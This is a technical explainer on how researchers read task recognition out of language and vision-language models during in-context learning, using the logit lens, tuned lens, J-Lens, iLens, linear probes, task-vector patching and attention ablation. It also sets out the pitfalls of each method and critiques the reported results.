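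For the food-flavour task, the image reading is "yes, none, anger, cerca, vegetables", which is consistent with the model having largely failed to recognise the task. The weak scores are consistent with this too. Patching scores only 17 percent. Prompting with images scores 35 percent, but always giving the most common answer would score 31 percent, and with 100 test queries a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. The 35 percent is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the task and the lens failed to show it.

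Luo and colleagues also made task vectors from written instructions. The vector for "The last word of the official currency of the country:" decodes to four symbols and the fragment "itos", but patching it in scores 22 percent. This is a better example of an effect without a readable task, because the word "currency" is missing from the readout even though simple copying from the instruction could have produced it.

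The effect is fragile, though. Swapping one pair of neighbouring letters in the instruction cut accuracy to 7 percent, and two swaps cut it to 14 percent. With the capitals instruction, which decodes to "city" and "headquarters", accuracy stayed between 58 and 65 percent after the same swaps.

In the food-colour task, the text examples decode to "yellow, pink, green, purple, orange", which are possible answers. The model may have represented the task as choosing from this set, which would count as recognition under Yang and colleagues' definition, or it may already have started to choose. A curve for the single word "color" would miss this form of recognition, and a rule that ends the task phase when answer words become dominant could exclude the phase entirely.

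The vector from the instruction "The color of the food:" decodes to "colors, color, colour". Patching in this vector scores 48 percent, close to the 53 percent for the vector from text examples. Two vectors can therefore have similar effects even though one decodes to the task's name and the other to its answers.

Low patching scores also need careful interpretation, because patching can fail even when the model knows the task. When Luo and colleagues switched to Idefics2's own chat format, the score for patching from image examples fell from 39 to 2 percent on food colours, while ordinary prompting with the same kind of examples went from 41 to 43 percent. The patched vector had stopped conveying the task, although the model could still do it.

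Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found something similar in Google's Gemma 3 text models. On two counting tasks, the models improved substantially with more examples, but task vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. The researchers suggest that such tasks may require the model to track several things, which a vector from one position may not capture.

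Their study also found that linear probes could identify, at most positions in the prompt, which of 14 tasks the examples illustrated. But vectors that could transfer the task formed only at certain tokens, chiefly the colon before an answer. Moving a vector from a position where the task is readable may therefore have no useful effect.

### Comparing the two at the same layer

Some of the mismatches in Idefics2 may come from comparing different layers. Luo and colleagues decoded the words at layer 18, but chose the patching layer separately, by its average accuracy on the validation examples. That layer was near the middle of Idefics2 and was used for all six tasks. For four of them, accuracy had a single sharp peak, so patching slightly away from a task's best layer could have greatly reduced its accuracy.

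Scores on the two food tasks instead rose to a peak and then levelled off in later layers. Luo and colleagues think this is because these tasks have few possible answers, so a late state that already leans towards one answer will often be right for another query too. A researcher could check this by counting how often the patched model answers the original prompt's query instead of the new query.

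The cleanest way to compare decoding with patching is to apply both at every layer on the same prompts. *Language Defaults Before Content* did this for translation from English and found that the two methods mostly agreed. Signs of English and the Latin alphabet appeared at layer 16 by both methods, and signs of Russian and Chinese at layer 24.

Gupta and colleagues found similar agreement in Pythia-6.9B. They defined a transition as the first layer at which the top-ranked words were exactly the allowed answers, such as A, B, C and D for a multiple-choice question. They then patched in states from a film-review task. The model still answered with a letter when they patched before the transition, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched after it. The patching did not depend on the lens, so this result supports the lens's estimate of where the transition occurs.

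*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that function vectors in text models worked best in roughly layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable only in layers 28 to 32, a gap of more than 20 layers. In one extreme case, adding a vector for capitals at layer 4 gave Llama-3.1-8B 88 percent accuracy. Yet without the vector, the right answer was among the top ten words on at most 5.6 percent of prompts at any layer.

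That gap is weak evidence about task words, because Nadaf decoded the answer rather than the task and used prompts with no demonstrations. The 5.6 percent figure is also suspiciously low. It comes from layer 32, the model's last, where the lens reading is the model's own output, and a model of this size can normally name capitals. The lens may have been scored against the wrong token, such as one without its leading space. Steering was also scored more leniently, counting as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens was scored on only the first.

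Billa found that the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer correlated closely with how strongly an added vector could change the answer. Across 24 sets of prompts, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, adding such vectors at layer 22 changed the answer, but adding them in the middle layers had no effect.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the vectors having different effects. Billa's push the model towards a particular answer, such as "Paris", which should work best once the model represents answers in a form close to its output. A function vector makes the model perform a particular task, so it has to be added while enough layers remain to perform it. For task recognition, the useful comparison is therefore between the layers where task words are readable and those where a task vector works. The layer where the answer first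 becomes readable is a poor substitute for either.

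## Recognising when the readout misleads

The logit lens can show an irrelevant word at a layer where the model has already recognised the task, or a convincing task word at a layer where it hasn't. This can happen even when the code is correct, because the method relies on three assumptions that can fail. The first is that middle layers store information in the same coordinates as the last layer, so that the unembedding matrix can decode it. The second is that the vocabulary contains a word for the task. The third is that the words most likely to come next reveal what the hidden state represents. All three are roughly true often enough for the lens to be useful, so the exceptions are easy to miss.

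### Middle layers with different coordinates

In the earlier toy example, the hidden state (7, 5, 1) decoded to "hateful". Suppose an earlier layer holds the same information with the first two numbers swapped, and a later layer swaps them back. At the earlier layer, the logit lens would decode (5, 7, 1) and give "yes" 52 percent and "hateful" 28 percent, with no sign that the reading is wrong.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes several ways the logit lens can mislead in text models. The logit lens ignores what later layers add, but they may add much the same vector on every prompt, and the decoded words make little sense without it. A few dimensions of the hidden state can also take extreme values at some layers and not at others. In Pythia-12B, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the rest. Even without these dimensions, the covariance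 of the hidden states drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer.

The logit lens sometimes produces obvious noise, such as fragments of words, or repeats the input. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens can also favour certain words whatever the prompt. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues measured this bias at 4 to 5 bits for most layers, which means roughly that the words the model tends to output received only a sixteenth to a thirty-second of their proper probability. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

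Noise in the early layers is not evidence that the model hasn't recognised the task yet. A flat curve is evidence against recognition only at layers where the lens is known to work on that model. One way to establish this is to check that the lens shows the task word at those layers when the prompt states the task outright.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer before decoding:

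$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

The matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers usually add. In the toy example, $A_l$ would swap the first two numbers back. Belrose and colleagues keep the model fixed and adjust $A_l$ and $b_l$ on ordinary text so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. They start with no correction and train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

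This greatly reduced the bias and gave better predictions of the final output. The correction is trained to match the model's own output rather than a researcher's labels, so training puts little pressure on it to learn facts that the model lacks. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it. A lens trained on Mistral might therefore work at the text positions of Idefics2, though this would need testing.

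The tuned lens's training target is also its main drawback for tracking task recognition. The researcher is looking for "capital", but the lens is trained to show "Athens". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, so the model first has to work out that the planet is Mars. From 38 percent of the model's depth onwards, the tuned lens showed "red", while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

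Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the early layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_l$, which is the same for every prompt. A tuned-lens reading from these layers may therefore reflect the training text more than the memes in the prompt.

The training text can also change a trained lens's readout. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text decoded the same hidden state into different languages. Fitting a second lens on different text is a useful check, and a task word that appears with only one of the two lenses is suspect.

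### The J-Lens

Gurnee and colleagues developed the J-Lens, or Jacobian lens, to correct the coordinates without training a predictor of the output. For each layer, they calculate

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

and decode $J_l h_l$ in place of $h_l$. The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ affects the final hidden state at the same position or a later one, $t'$. They average it over positions and over 1,000 text sequences, which gives one matrix per layer. If that matrix changed nothing, the J-Lens would be the logit lens.

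On the planet prompt, the J-Lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below 58 percent of the model's depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". It therefore missed "color", which names the requested attribute and is the kind of word that matters for task recognition.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step. The J-Lens found more of these steps than the logit lens on every set, though only modestly more on two. The tuned lens found the fewest. They still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice, because it shows much of the same content as the J-Lens in the layers where it works. In roughly the first third of the model, even the J-Lens produced noise, and they don't know whether those layers lack nameable content or hold it in a form the lens can't decode.

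A J-Lens reading also means something slightly different. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret it as an average over the outputs that a hidden state would lead to. A word can score highly because the model is inclined to use it a few tokens later, even if it is an unlikely next word.

It is less clear how well the method works on other models. The title of one LessWrong post, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure on a much smaller model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't established how their findings depend on model size. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) argues that averaging over all positions suits a text model but not a sequence that mixes image, text and template tokens. It introduces an adapted version, MC-Lens, which uses different sets of positions for the vision encoder and the language model.

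### iLens

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) does the conversion with the model's own remaining layers. It runs one hidden state through them but blocks attention to every other position, so that no new information can enter from the prompt. The feed-forward networks work as usual. Over the last fifth of the model, it gradually scales down what each layer adds, because late layers push the state towards the next word. It then decodes the result in the ordinary way. The method needs no training, but it requires more computation than a single matrix multiplication.

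They tested it on 14 models that take images, using five tests of whether visual tokens decode to an object's shape, colour, identity or attributes, or to an interaction between objects. The score is the percentage of targets that appear among the ten most probable words, averaged over layers. These are the averages over the five tests for the models in their main comparison:

| Model | Logit lens | J-Lens | iLens |
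|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.1 | 13.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.6 | 38.8 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.9 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 38.7 | 63.3 |
| Show-o2-7B | 15.8 | 47.6 | 79.0 |

Target words also appeared much earlier with iLens than with the logit lens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they first reached the top ten at an average of 31 percent of the model's depth with iLens and 68 percent with the logit lens, counting targets that never appeared as 100 percent. The J-Lens did worse than the logit lens on this model, so a correction that improves readouts on text can make them worse on images.

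Banayeeanzade and colleagues' five text tests are more relevant to task recognition than their visual tests, because researchers look for task words at the last position. The gains were smaller on the text tests. On Qwen3.5-9B, iLens averaged 25.9, compared with 23.2 for the J-Lens and 16.2 for the logit lens.

One of the text tests is fairly close to task recognition. It uses prompts such as the Spanish for "the opposite of big is" and checks the readout for the relation between the words, as well as the words themselves and the answer. On this test, the plain logit lens outperformed iLens on three of the five models in the main table. None of the tests used demonstrations, so it remains unknown which lens is best for in-context learning.

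An iLens reading can also include steps that the model had not yet taken at the layer in question, because the remaining layers can carry them out. If a hidden state contains "Greece" and "capital", later feed-forward networks may turn them into "Athens". An early "Athens" then shows that the state held enough information to produce the answer, but the model may not have produced it yet. iLens will therefore tend to give an earlier onset than the logit lens, so an iLens onset for one model is not comparable with a logit-lens onset for another.

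### What probes find before the lens does

A linear probe doesn't require the hidden state to share the output layer's coordinates, because it is trained to find the relevant directions. Comparing a probe with the logit lens on the same prompts can therefore show how many layers later the lens detects the task.

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile et al., 2026) compares a probe with the logit lens at the last position of the prompt, using four sets of image questions. The probe's accuracy levelled off near that of the full model at around layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in InternVL2-8B and layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, 40 to 60 percent of the way through each model. Logit-lens accuracy rose only later. The researchers conclude that the middle layers already separate right answers from wrong ones, and that later layers convert them into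 output words.

In another experiment on that conversion, they gave the models pictures to classify, with ten lettered options, and shuffled the letters between questions. Pictures of the same class had similar hidden states in the middle layers, but in later layers the states grouped by letter instead. The model apparently represents "dog" first and "B" afterwards, so a lens that tracks only the letters will detect the answer later than the model first represents it. The same could happen with memes if a model first represents a meme as hateful and only later converts that into "yes".

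Text models show a similar delay. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that on analogy questions in Gemma-2-9B, the linear-probe readout typically rose earlier than the logit-lens readout.

Shinde's *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a compressed version of Mamba-2, a text model that does not use attention. The hidden states of factual prompts grouped most clearly by category at layer 3 of 48, but the logit lens fails at such early layers. Shinde attributes this failure to the early layers working in a space unrelated to the vocabulary.

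But the same analysis shows how a probe could make a model seem to recognise more than it does. Categories whose prompts all used the same template, such as "The capital of [X] is", separated almost at once. Categories with varied wording, such as physics and medicine, barely separated at layer 2 and never formed clear groups. The early grouping therefore followed the wording more than the subject, and a probe could identify many categories from the template alone. A probe trained to tell Li and colleagues' easier meme prompts from their harder ones would have the same flaw, because it could succeed by detecting "foo".

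Probes can also find information that has nothing to do with the task. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a particular object was in a picture. Linear probes on the hidden states could predict almost everything else about the scene, including the colours and number of the background objects. A probe that detects hateful memes would therefore probably succeed even if the model's task were to count people. To track task recognition, a probe has to predict which task the demonstrations illustrate rather than a property of the query.

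The prompts with a hate rule and a person rule suit this well, since they share memes and wording. The researcher would train a probe to classify prompts by rule, then test it on memes left out of training. The order of the memes has to vary, or the probe could learn the position of the second "yes" instead of the rule. If the probe works from layer 12 but the balance between Deep and Person words changes only at layer 18, the lens probably shows the rule six layers late.

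More powerful probes need more care, because they can learn the task themselves. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) suggests using control tasks, in which the probe must learn arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels proves little about the model. Nadaf used such a control with a small neural network as the probe. When the task was to name an object's colour, the probe's ten best guesses included the right colour more than 82 percent of the time. The control showed that this was a shortcut, since objects come in few colours and ten guesses cover most of them.

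The probe was informative where Nadaf's control found no such problem. In ten cases, adding a vector made a model perform a task even though the logit lens never showed the answer. The probe found the answer in five of them. The earlier doubts about how Nadaf scored the lens apply here too, but the other five cases suggest that the information may still be present when neither method finds the answer.

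Billa quantifies the comparison at each layer with the probe gap. A small network learns to correct the hidden state before the unembedding matrix decodes it, and the gap is the accuracy of this corrected reading minus that of the logit lens. If the corrected reading is right on 80 percent of prompts and the logit lens on 20 percent, the gap is 60 points, and a flat logit-lens curve at that layer means very little.

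### Tasks without a one-word name

A better lens can't help if the vocabulary has no word for the task. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the equivalent problem for objects. Models had to match an item in one picture to one of four in another, so guessing would score 25 percent. The items with familiar names included a bicycle pedal, a celebrity's face and a star. Those without included a joint in the bicycle's frame, an invented face and a random squiggle.

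The researchers also picked the option whose hidden states at the best layer were most similar to those of the reference item, ignoring the model's answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent.

| Items to match | Model's answer, named | Model's answer, unnamed | Hidden states, named | Hidden states, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of objects | 53.8 | 40.3 | 68.6 | 61.6 |
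| Faces | 83.9 | 65.7 | 92.8 | 74.1 |
| Shapes | 99.7 | 57.1 | 100 | 86.1 |

The squiggles are the clearest case. The hidden states were enough to match 86 percent of them, but the model matched only 57 percent.

The logit lens showed a similar contrast. In Gemma-3-12B, a visual token from a star decoded to words like "and" and "from" until about layer 30, then to "triangle" and "pointed", and at around layer 34 to "star". In the deepest layers it decoded to "five", presumably for the number of points. A token from an unknown shape decoded to "legs", which someone who didn't know what was in the picture might have mistaken for a meaningful readout.

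Shahgir and colleagues then taught the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles. Learning ordinary nouns such as "cup" raised its matching accuracy from 29.0 to 86.0 percent, and even learning random strings such as "0QK2Z2" raised it to 62.8 percent. The decoded words for different squiggles also became more distinct. But a model can get better at a task while its readout becomes less informative. When they trained the model directly on matching, it reached 98.7 percent on new squiggles of the same complexity, but the decoded words were less distinct than after it had learned ordinary names.

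These readings come from visual tokens, so extending them to tasks is an inference, though a plausible one. "Capital" and "currency" are like the star, while a rule such as "yes if the two largest objects touch" is like the squiggle. For such a rule, the lens may show a loosely related or meaningless word even if the model applies the rule perfectly. Naming an animal's young is somewhere in between. English has no everyday word for that relation, which may be why the readings for this task mixed general words with possible answers.

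The newer lenses are also limited to single tokens. The J-Lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so Gurnee and colleagues see "prompt injection" only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". Banayeeanzade and colleagues discard any word form that takes more than one token.

The logit lens may miss a task that has no common name. One way to check is to compare that task with a named one that the model performs equally well. If task words appear only for the named task, the difference probably comes from the vocabulary. A probe can then test whether the model's hidden states encode the unnamed task.

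Researchers can also compare hidden states with other hidden states instead of a list of words. *LatentLens* (2026) matches visual tokens to the hidden states of words in context, and this made more of the tokens interpretable than the logit lens did at every layer. A researcher could similarly compare the hidden state at the last position of an image prompt with those of text prompts that illustrate various tasks. This would show which known task the state most resembles, without requiring a name for the task.

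### Tasks the model performs without naming

Even when a task has a name, a model may perform it without that name appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the same passage after two different questions. When asked to predict the next word, which had to be an adjective, Claude answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the J-Lens readings. When Claude was asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" did appear. The same pattern held for the past tense. In every case the predicted word had the right property, so the model was using the property whether or not its name appeared.

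In-context learning prompts usually require the model to perform a task, not name it, so a model that is well practised at the task might do it without the task word ever becoming probable. That could be why "sentiment" hardly appeared when Zhao and colleagues looked inside text models working on film reviews. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that when a model continues a complex pattern from earlier in the text, the lens may show a flat distribution over words until the last few layers.

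The wording of the prompt can have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues begin their prompt by telling the model to think about what the target task is, which might make the task's name more probable than it would be in an ordinary prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that when they told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" became the top reading across a range of layers. Comparing readings with and without the opening instruction would show how much of the Deep score depends on it.

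It also helps to run the same demonstrations with an ending that asks the model to name the task. If the model answers "detecting hateful memes" but the readout for the ordinary prompt shows no Deep words, the model can identify the task. Either the lens missed the task name in the ordinary prompt, or the model represents the name only when asked.

### Words that are probable for other reasons

Some task words become probable even though the model hasn't inferred the task. They may be common words that the lens ranks highly for any input, words carried over from the prompt, or words associated with something in the input. For example, a photograph of the singer Jungkook decoded first to his name and then to "BTS", his group, though nothing in the prompt asked about music. A meme about a politician could likewise bring up "offensive" because people often use that word about him.

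Chat models add another source of error. Gurnee and colleagues found that, after training as an assistant, Claude's readings included reactions such as safety concerns while it was still processing the user's message. "Harmful", "offensive" and "inappropriate" are in the Deep list, but a chat model would also use them to refuse a request or give a warning. A hateful query meme could therefore raise the Deep score in a model that has not identified what "yes" stands for. Readings from the base version of the same model, or from demonstrations that follow the person rule, would help to separate this reaction from task recognition.

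A task word may also be probable because the model is about to output it. If the model tends to answer in sentences, "hateful" may be probable because the reply will begin "Hateful content like this". This is easy to spot in the last layer's output. If Deep words are still near the top there, they are candidate answers, and their rise in the middle layers may just be the answer forming. A task word that fades in the last few layers is less worrying, because the answer normally replaces it there.

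Even the curves for "yes" and "no" contain information about the picture as well as the model's judgement. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes on only the tuned-lens values of the top two words across layers, and the probes could still recover much about the picture, including details the question didn't mention. If the curves differ between two sets of memes, the reason could be the colours or the number of objects. Using the same images in both conditions rules out that explanation.

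The most common faults look like this:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments or punctuation in early layers | Different coordinates | Try the J-Lens or iLens; train a probe |
| The input token, or its usual stand-in, at most layers | The lens is echoing the input | See whether a stated task produces task words at those layers |
| The same words lead on every prompt | Bias towards certain words | Subtract each word's average on unrelated prompts |
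| The tuned lens shows the answer very early and no task word | The correction predicts the output | Compare with the logit lens and J-Lens |
| A task word appears with only one trained lens | The training text shaped the lens | Fit another lens on different text |
| A probe succeeds many layers before the lens | Information not yet in vocabulary form, or a shortcut in the probe | Use matched wording, new images and a control task |
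| Good accuracy but no task word at any layer | No one-word name, or the model doesn't need the name | Ask the model to name the task; compare with a named task |
| A specific but irrelevant word, such as "legs" | Nearest available word for something unnamed | Repeat with other images of the same kind |
| Task words rise whatever the demonstrations show | Association with the query, or a chat model's reaction to it | Change the rule but keep the images; try the base model |
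| Task words remain high in the last layer | The model is about to say them | Read the model's full answer |
| Task words vanish in the last few layers | Normal switch to the next output word | Judge recognition from the middle layers |

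## Testing whether the model uses what the readout shows

A readout can pass every check so far even if the model doesn't use what it shows to reach its answer. Suppose "hateful" becomes probable at layer 18 when the demonstrations follow the hate rule and stays improbable when they follow the person rule, and a probe gives the same result. The model could still be finding the demonstration meme most like the query and copying its label, which requires no idea of what the labels mean. In that case, "hateful" would be a by-product. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism of this kind in small transformers that they trained on synthetic classification tasks.

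The model's answers are the weakest evidence about whether it uses what the readout shows, because different internal processes can produce the same answer. Attention weights are somewhat better, since they show which earlier positions a token could draw on, but they don't show what information it took from them or whether that information affected the answer. The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's internal state during a run and seeing whether the answer changes. A researcher can remove part of the state (ablation) or replace it with state from another run (patching).

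Wang and Li, who presented their paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, applied all three kinds of test to their odd-one-out task.

### Sorting the wrong answers

In each item of this task, one object stands out by colour and another by shape, and the demonstrations imply which of the two to name. Wang and Li generated 2,000 items, half for each rule, from four shapes and ten colours. They presented each item both as a sentence and as a picture, so only the form of the input differs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

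| Model | Text, no examples | Images, no examples | Text, four examples | Images, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 43.6 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 44.6 | 91.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 48.0 | 89.7 | 78.8 |

Without examples, a model can't tell whether to answer with the colour or the shape. Even if it picked out both odd objects perfectly, it would be right only half the time, and most of the scores without examples are close to that. Low scores there therefore don't mean the models misread the pictures.

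Wang and Li then used string matching to separate answers that named the wrong feature from those that named the right feature but the wrong object. Both kinds of error were more common with images than with text.

This sorting probably understates how often the model fails to recognise the task, because a model that picks a feature at random will pick the right one half the time. If 15 percent of answers name the wrong feature, the model may have been guessing on about 30 percent of the queries. Wang and Li point out that a wrong-feature answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have inferred the rule from the examples and then failed to apply it to the query.

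Wang and Li call these two steps task mapping construction, which is working out the rule within the demonstrations, and task mapping transfer, which is applying that rule to the query. Answers alone can't separate the two steps, so they examined the model's attention.

### What the labels and the last token attend to

One experiment measured how much each demonstration's label token attended to three parts of the demonstration's image: the correct odd object, the object that is odd by the other feature, and everything else. In the middle layers, attention to the correct object rose to a clear peak. The rise was about the same whether or not the model went on to answer the query correctly.

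By contrast, the last token of the prompt barely attended to the demonstration labels, or to the image regions they referred to, in the middle layers. Its attention to them rose only in later layers, after the labels' attention to the correct object had weakened. Wang and Li conclude that the models construct the mapping in the middle layers but often fail to transfer it.

They found the same pattern on 50 questions about more realistic images, whose relevant regions they marked by hand. In Gemma-3-12B, a label's attention to the right region was about 0.02 to 0.05 in layers 11 to 23, compared with 0.003 to 0.006 elsewhere. The last token's attention to the demonstrations was around 0.0001 in layers 10 to 20 and rose to around 0.001 from layer 29.

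The labels in the odd-one-out task describe the object, which weakens the evidence for construction. A model might attend to the gray object at the word "gray" because the word matches it, without having inferred that the rule is about colour. A useful control would put "gray" after an image in which a gray object is present but is not the odd one out. If attention from the label to that object is just as strong, the peak reflects word matching. Labels such as "yes" and "no" would avoid the problem.

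Attention is also a poor guide to what a head passes on. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks the attention heads of four vision-language models both as "pointers" and as "writers". In each model, only 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointers were also among the top 100 writers. A head can therefore attend strongly to the right image but contribute little to what the model does with it.

### Making image attention uniform

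To test whether focused attention matters, Wang and Li replaced the models' attention over image tokens with a uniform distribution, so that every part of an image received the same weight. With four examples, accuracy fell from 69.1 to 45.4 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 78.5 to 52.2 percent for the larger Qwen model, and from 72.9 to 50.6 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

The models clearly need to attend to particular parts of the images. It is less clear which images matter, because the change also affected the query, and seeing the query less well would itself lower accuracy. Accuracy fell to near 50 percent, which is what a model would get if it could see the query but didn't know the rule. A model that knew the rule but couldn't see the query would get about 18 percent by guessing. But a model that knew the rule and saw the query poorly could also score near 50 percent. Sorting the errors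 again after the change would help distinguish these explanations, since only a model that has lost the rule should name the wrong feature more often, but Wang and Li give only overall accuracy.

Gemma-3-27B fell to 0.0 percent. Losing the rule can't explain a score that low, since the model scored 48 percent with no examples. The intervention probably broke its output altogether, so this result shouldn't count as evidence about task recognition.

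The starting score of 69.1 percent also differs from the 63.6 percent in the first comparison, although both are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four image examples. This is probably because Wang and Li used two test sets. The first comparison used 1,000 queries from the generated items, while later experiments used 290 queries in the format of TrueMICL, an existing benchmark. But this doesn't explain why Gemma-3-12B has the same score, 72.93, in both places. The scores without examples reported beside the intervention results also come from the first comparison. The drop of 23.7 points is safe to quote because both of its numbers come from the same experiment, but the claim that accuracy returned to the level without examples may be based on scores from two different test sets.

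Finally, Wang and Li tried to repair the transfer. They found the layer where the labels' attention to their images was most concentrated, then strengthened the query's attention to those image regions in later layers. This should help a lot if poor transfer is the main bottleneck, but the gain never exceeded 1.2 points across four models and four datasets. In a separate sweep of settings on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best strength gained 0.69 points over no change, or two queries out of 290. The repair may be too crude, but these small gains add little support for the diagnosis.

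### Reading more than the last token

If a model can construct a task mapping at the label tokens without transferring it to the last token, a logit-lens reading at the last token will miss it. A flat curve for "hateful" in that reading is then evidence that the mapping hasn't reached the last token, but weaker evidence that the model hasn't recognised the task at any position.

The late rise in attention conflicts less than it seems to with the Idefics2 readings, in which task words led at the last position from about halfway through the model. Gemma-3-12B has 48 layers, so layer 29 is only 60 percent of the way through. Information can also reach the last token indirectly, through the query's text, which may have attended to the demonstrations in earlier layers. Low attention to the labels in the middle layers therefore doesn't prove that the last token lacks information about the task.

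Logit-lens readings at the label tokens are hard to interpret, so a linear probe is more suitable there. A researcher can use the hate-rule and person-rule prompts to train two probes to predict which rule a prompt follows, one at the final demonstration label and one at the last token. If only the probe at the label succeeds, the model has probably constructed the mapping without transferring it to the last token. This test wouldn't work on the odd-one-out task, because the word "gray" reveals the rule.

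### Keeping the image and changing the question

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, used probes to work out what the last token represents at each layer. They showed models photographs of dogs and asked a yes-or-no question, whether the image showed an animal. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the breed from the last token's hidden state. They then changed the question and tested the same probes, without retraining, on new photographs. A drop in a probe's accuracy means that the new wording has changed how that layer represents the picture.

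| Change to the question | Expected answer | Probe accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "show" becomes "feature" | yes | Stable in layers 1–4, down about 40 percent at layer 13, then recovers |
| "animal" becomes "plane" | no | Drops in the middle layers and stays low |
| yes/no becomes 1/0 | 1 | Rises in layers 12–15, then declines |

The last row is the most useful for task recognition. In layers 12 to 15, the hidden state seems to depend on the decision but only slightly on its wording. In later layers, the wording matters more. LLaVA-Next, which uses the same type of language model as LLaVA-1.5, showed nearly the same pattern. In Qwen2-VL, the corresponding rise ran from layer 10 to layer 20.

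Yu and Lee call these stages visual grounding, lexical integration, semantic reasoning and answer formatting, but the data don't fully support these labels. When a probe fails after "feature" replaces "show", the model may still represent the breed in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect. The prompts also contained one image and stated the task, so the layer numbers may not apply to in-context learning.

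The method carries over better. A researcher could train a probe to tell the hate rule from the person rule in prompts answered "yes" or "no", then test it on prompts answered "1" or "0". If the probe still works in the middle layers, it is probably detecting the rule. If it fails, it may have learned something about the answer words instead. Neither result would show that the model uses the rule.

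### Evidence the model has but doesn't use

A model can also encode the information it needs and still answer wrongly. Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. Their probes detected both the object and its correct attribute inside the model for 84.4 percent of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

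Since a probe can report evidence that isn't there, they also calculated a lower bound. They added visual noise to the object, ran the probes again on the same errors, and used

$$\text{encoded but unused} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence detected})}{P(\text{no evidence detected after adding noise})}$$

If the probes often report evidence even for a badly degraded object, the denominator is small and the bound falls. The bounds were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen. They rest on the assumption that the probes would report no evidence at least as often when it was truly absent as they did after the noise.

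To test the diagnosis causally, Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from text tokens to the object. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12 percent of the other errors. The difference supports their account. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence, which should have been fixable on this account, remained. Either more attention is often not enough, or the model could not use some of the detected evidence.

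The equivalent for task recognition is to count how many wrong answers occur when the readout clearly shows the right task. If Deep words are high in the readout for most of a model's errors on memes, better demonstrations may not help much, because the problem is probably in judging the query or applying the rule.

### Removing attention heads

A causal test needs a target, and attention heads are a natural one, since only they can move information from the demonstrations to the last token. To find the task-recognition heads in text models, Yang and colleagues score each head by

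$$\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{Y}\, a \rVert$$

where $a$ is the head's output at the last position, and $\mathrm{Proj}_Y$ keeps only the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the labels' unembedding weights. A high score marks a head that favours the labels as a group. A second score finds the task-learning heads, which favour the correct one.

They then removed the top 3 percent of each type of head from Llama-3-8B and tested it with eight demonstrations from each of seven datasets. They measured accuracy and the proportion of answers that belonged to the label set. Without the recognition heads, this proportion fell from nearly 100 to about 20 percent, and accuracy fell with it. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30 percent, but the proportion of valid labels fell by only about 10 percent, so most answers were still labels but more of them were wrong.

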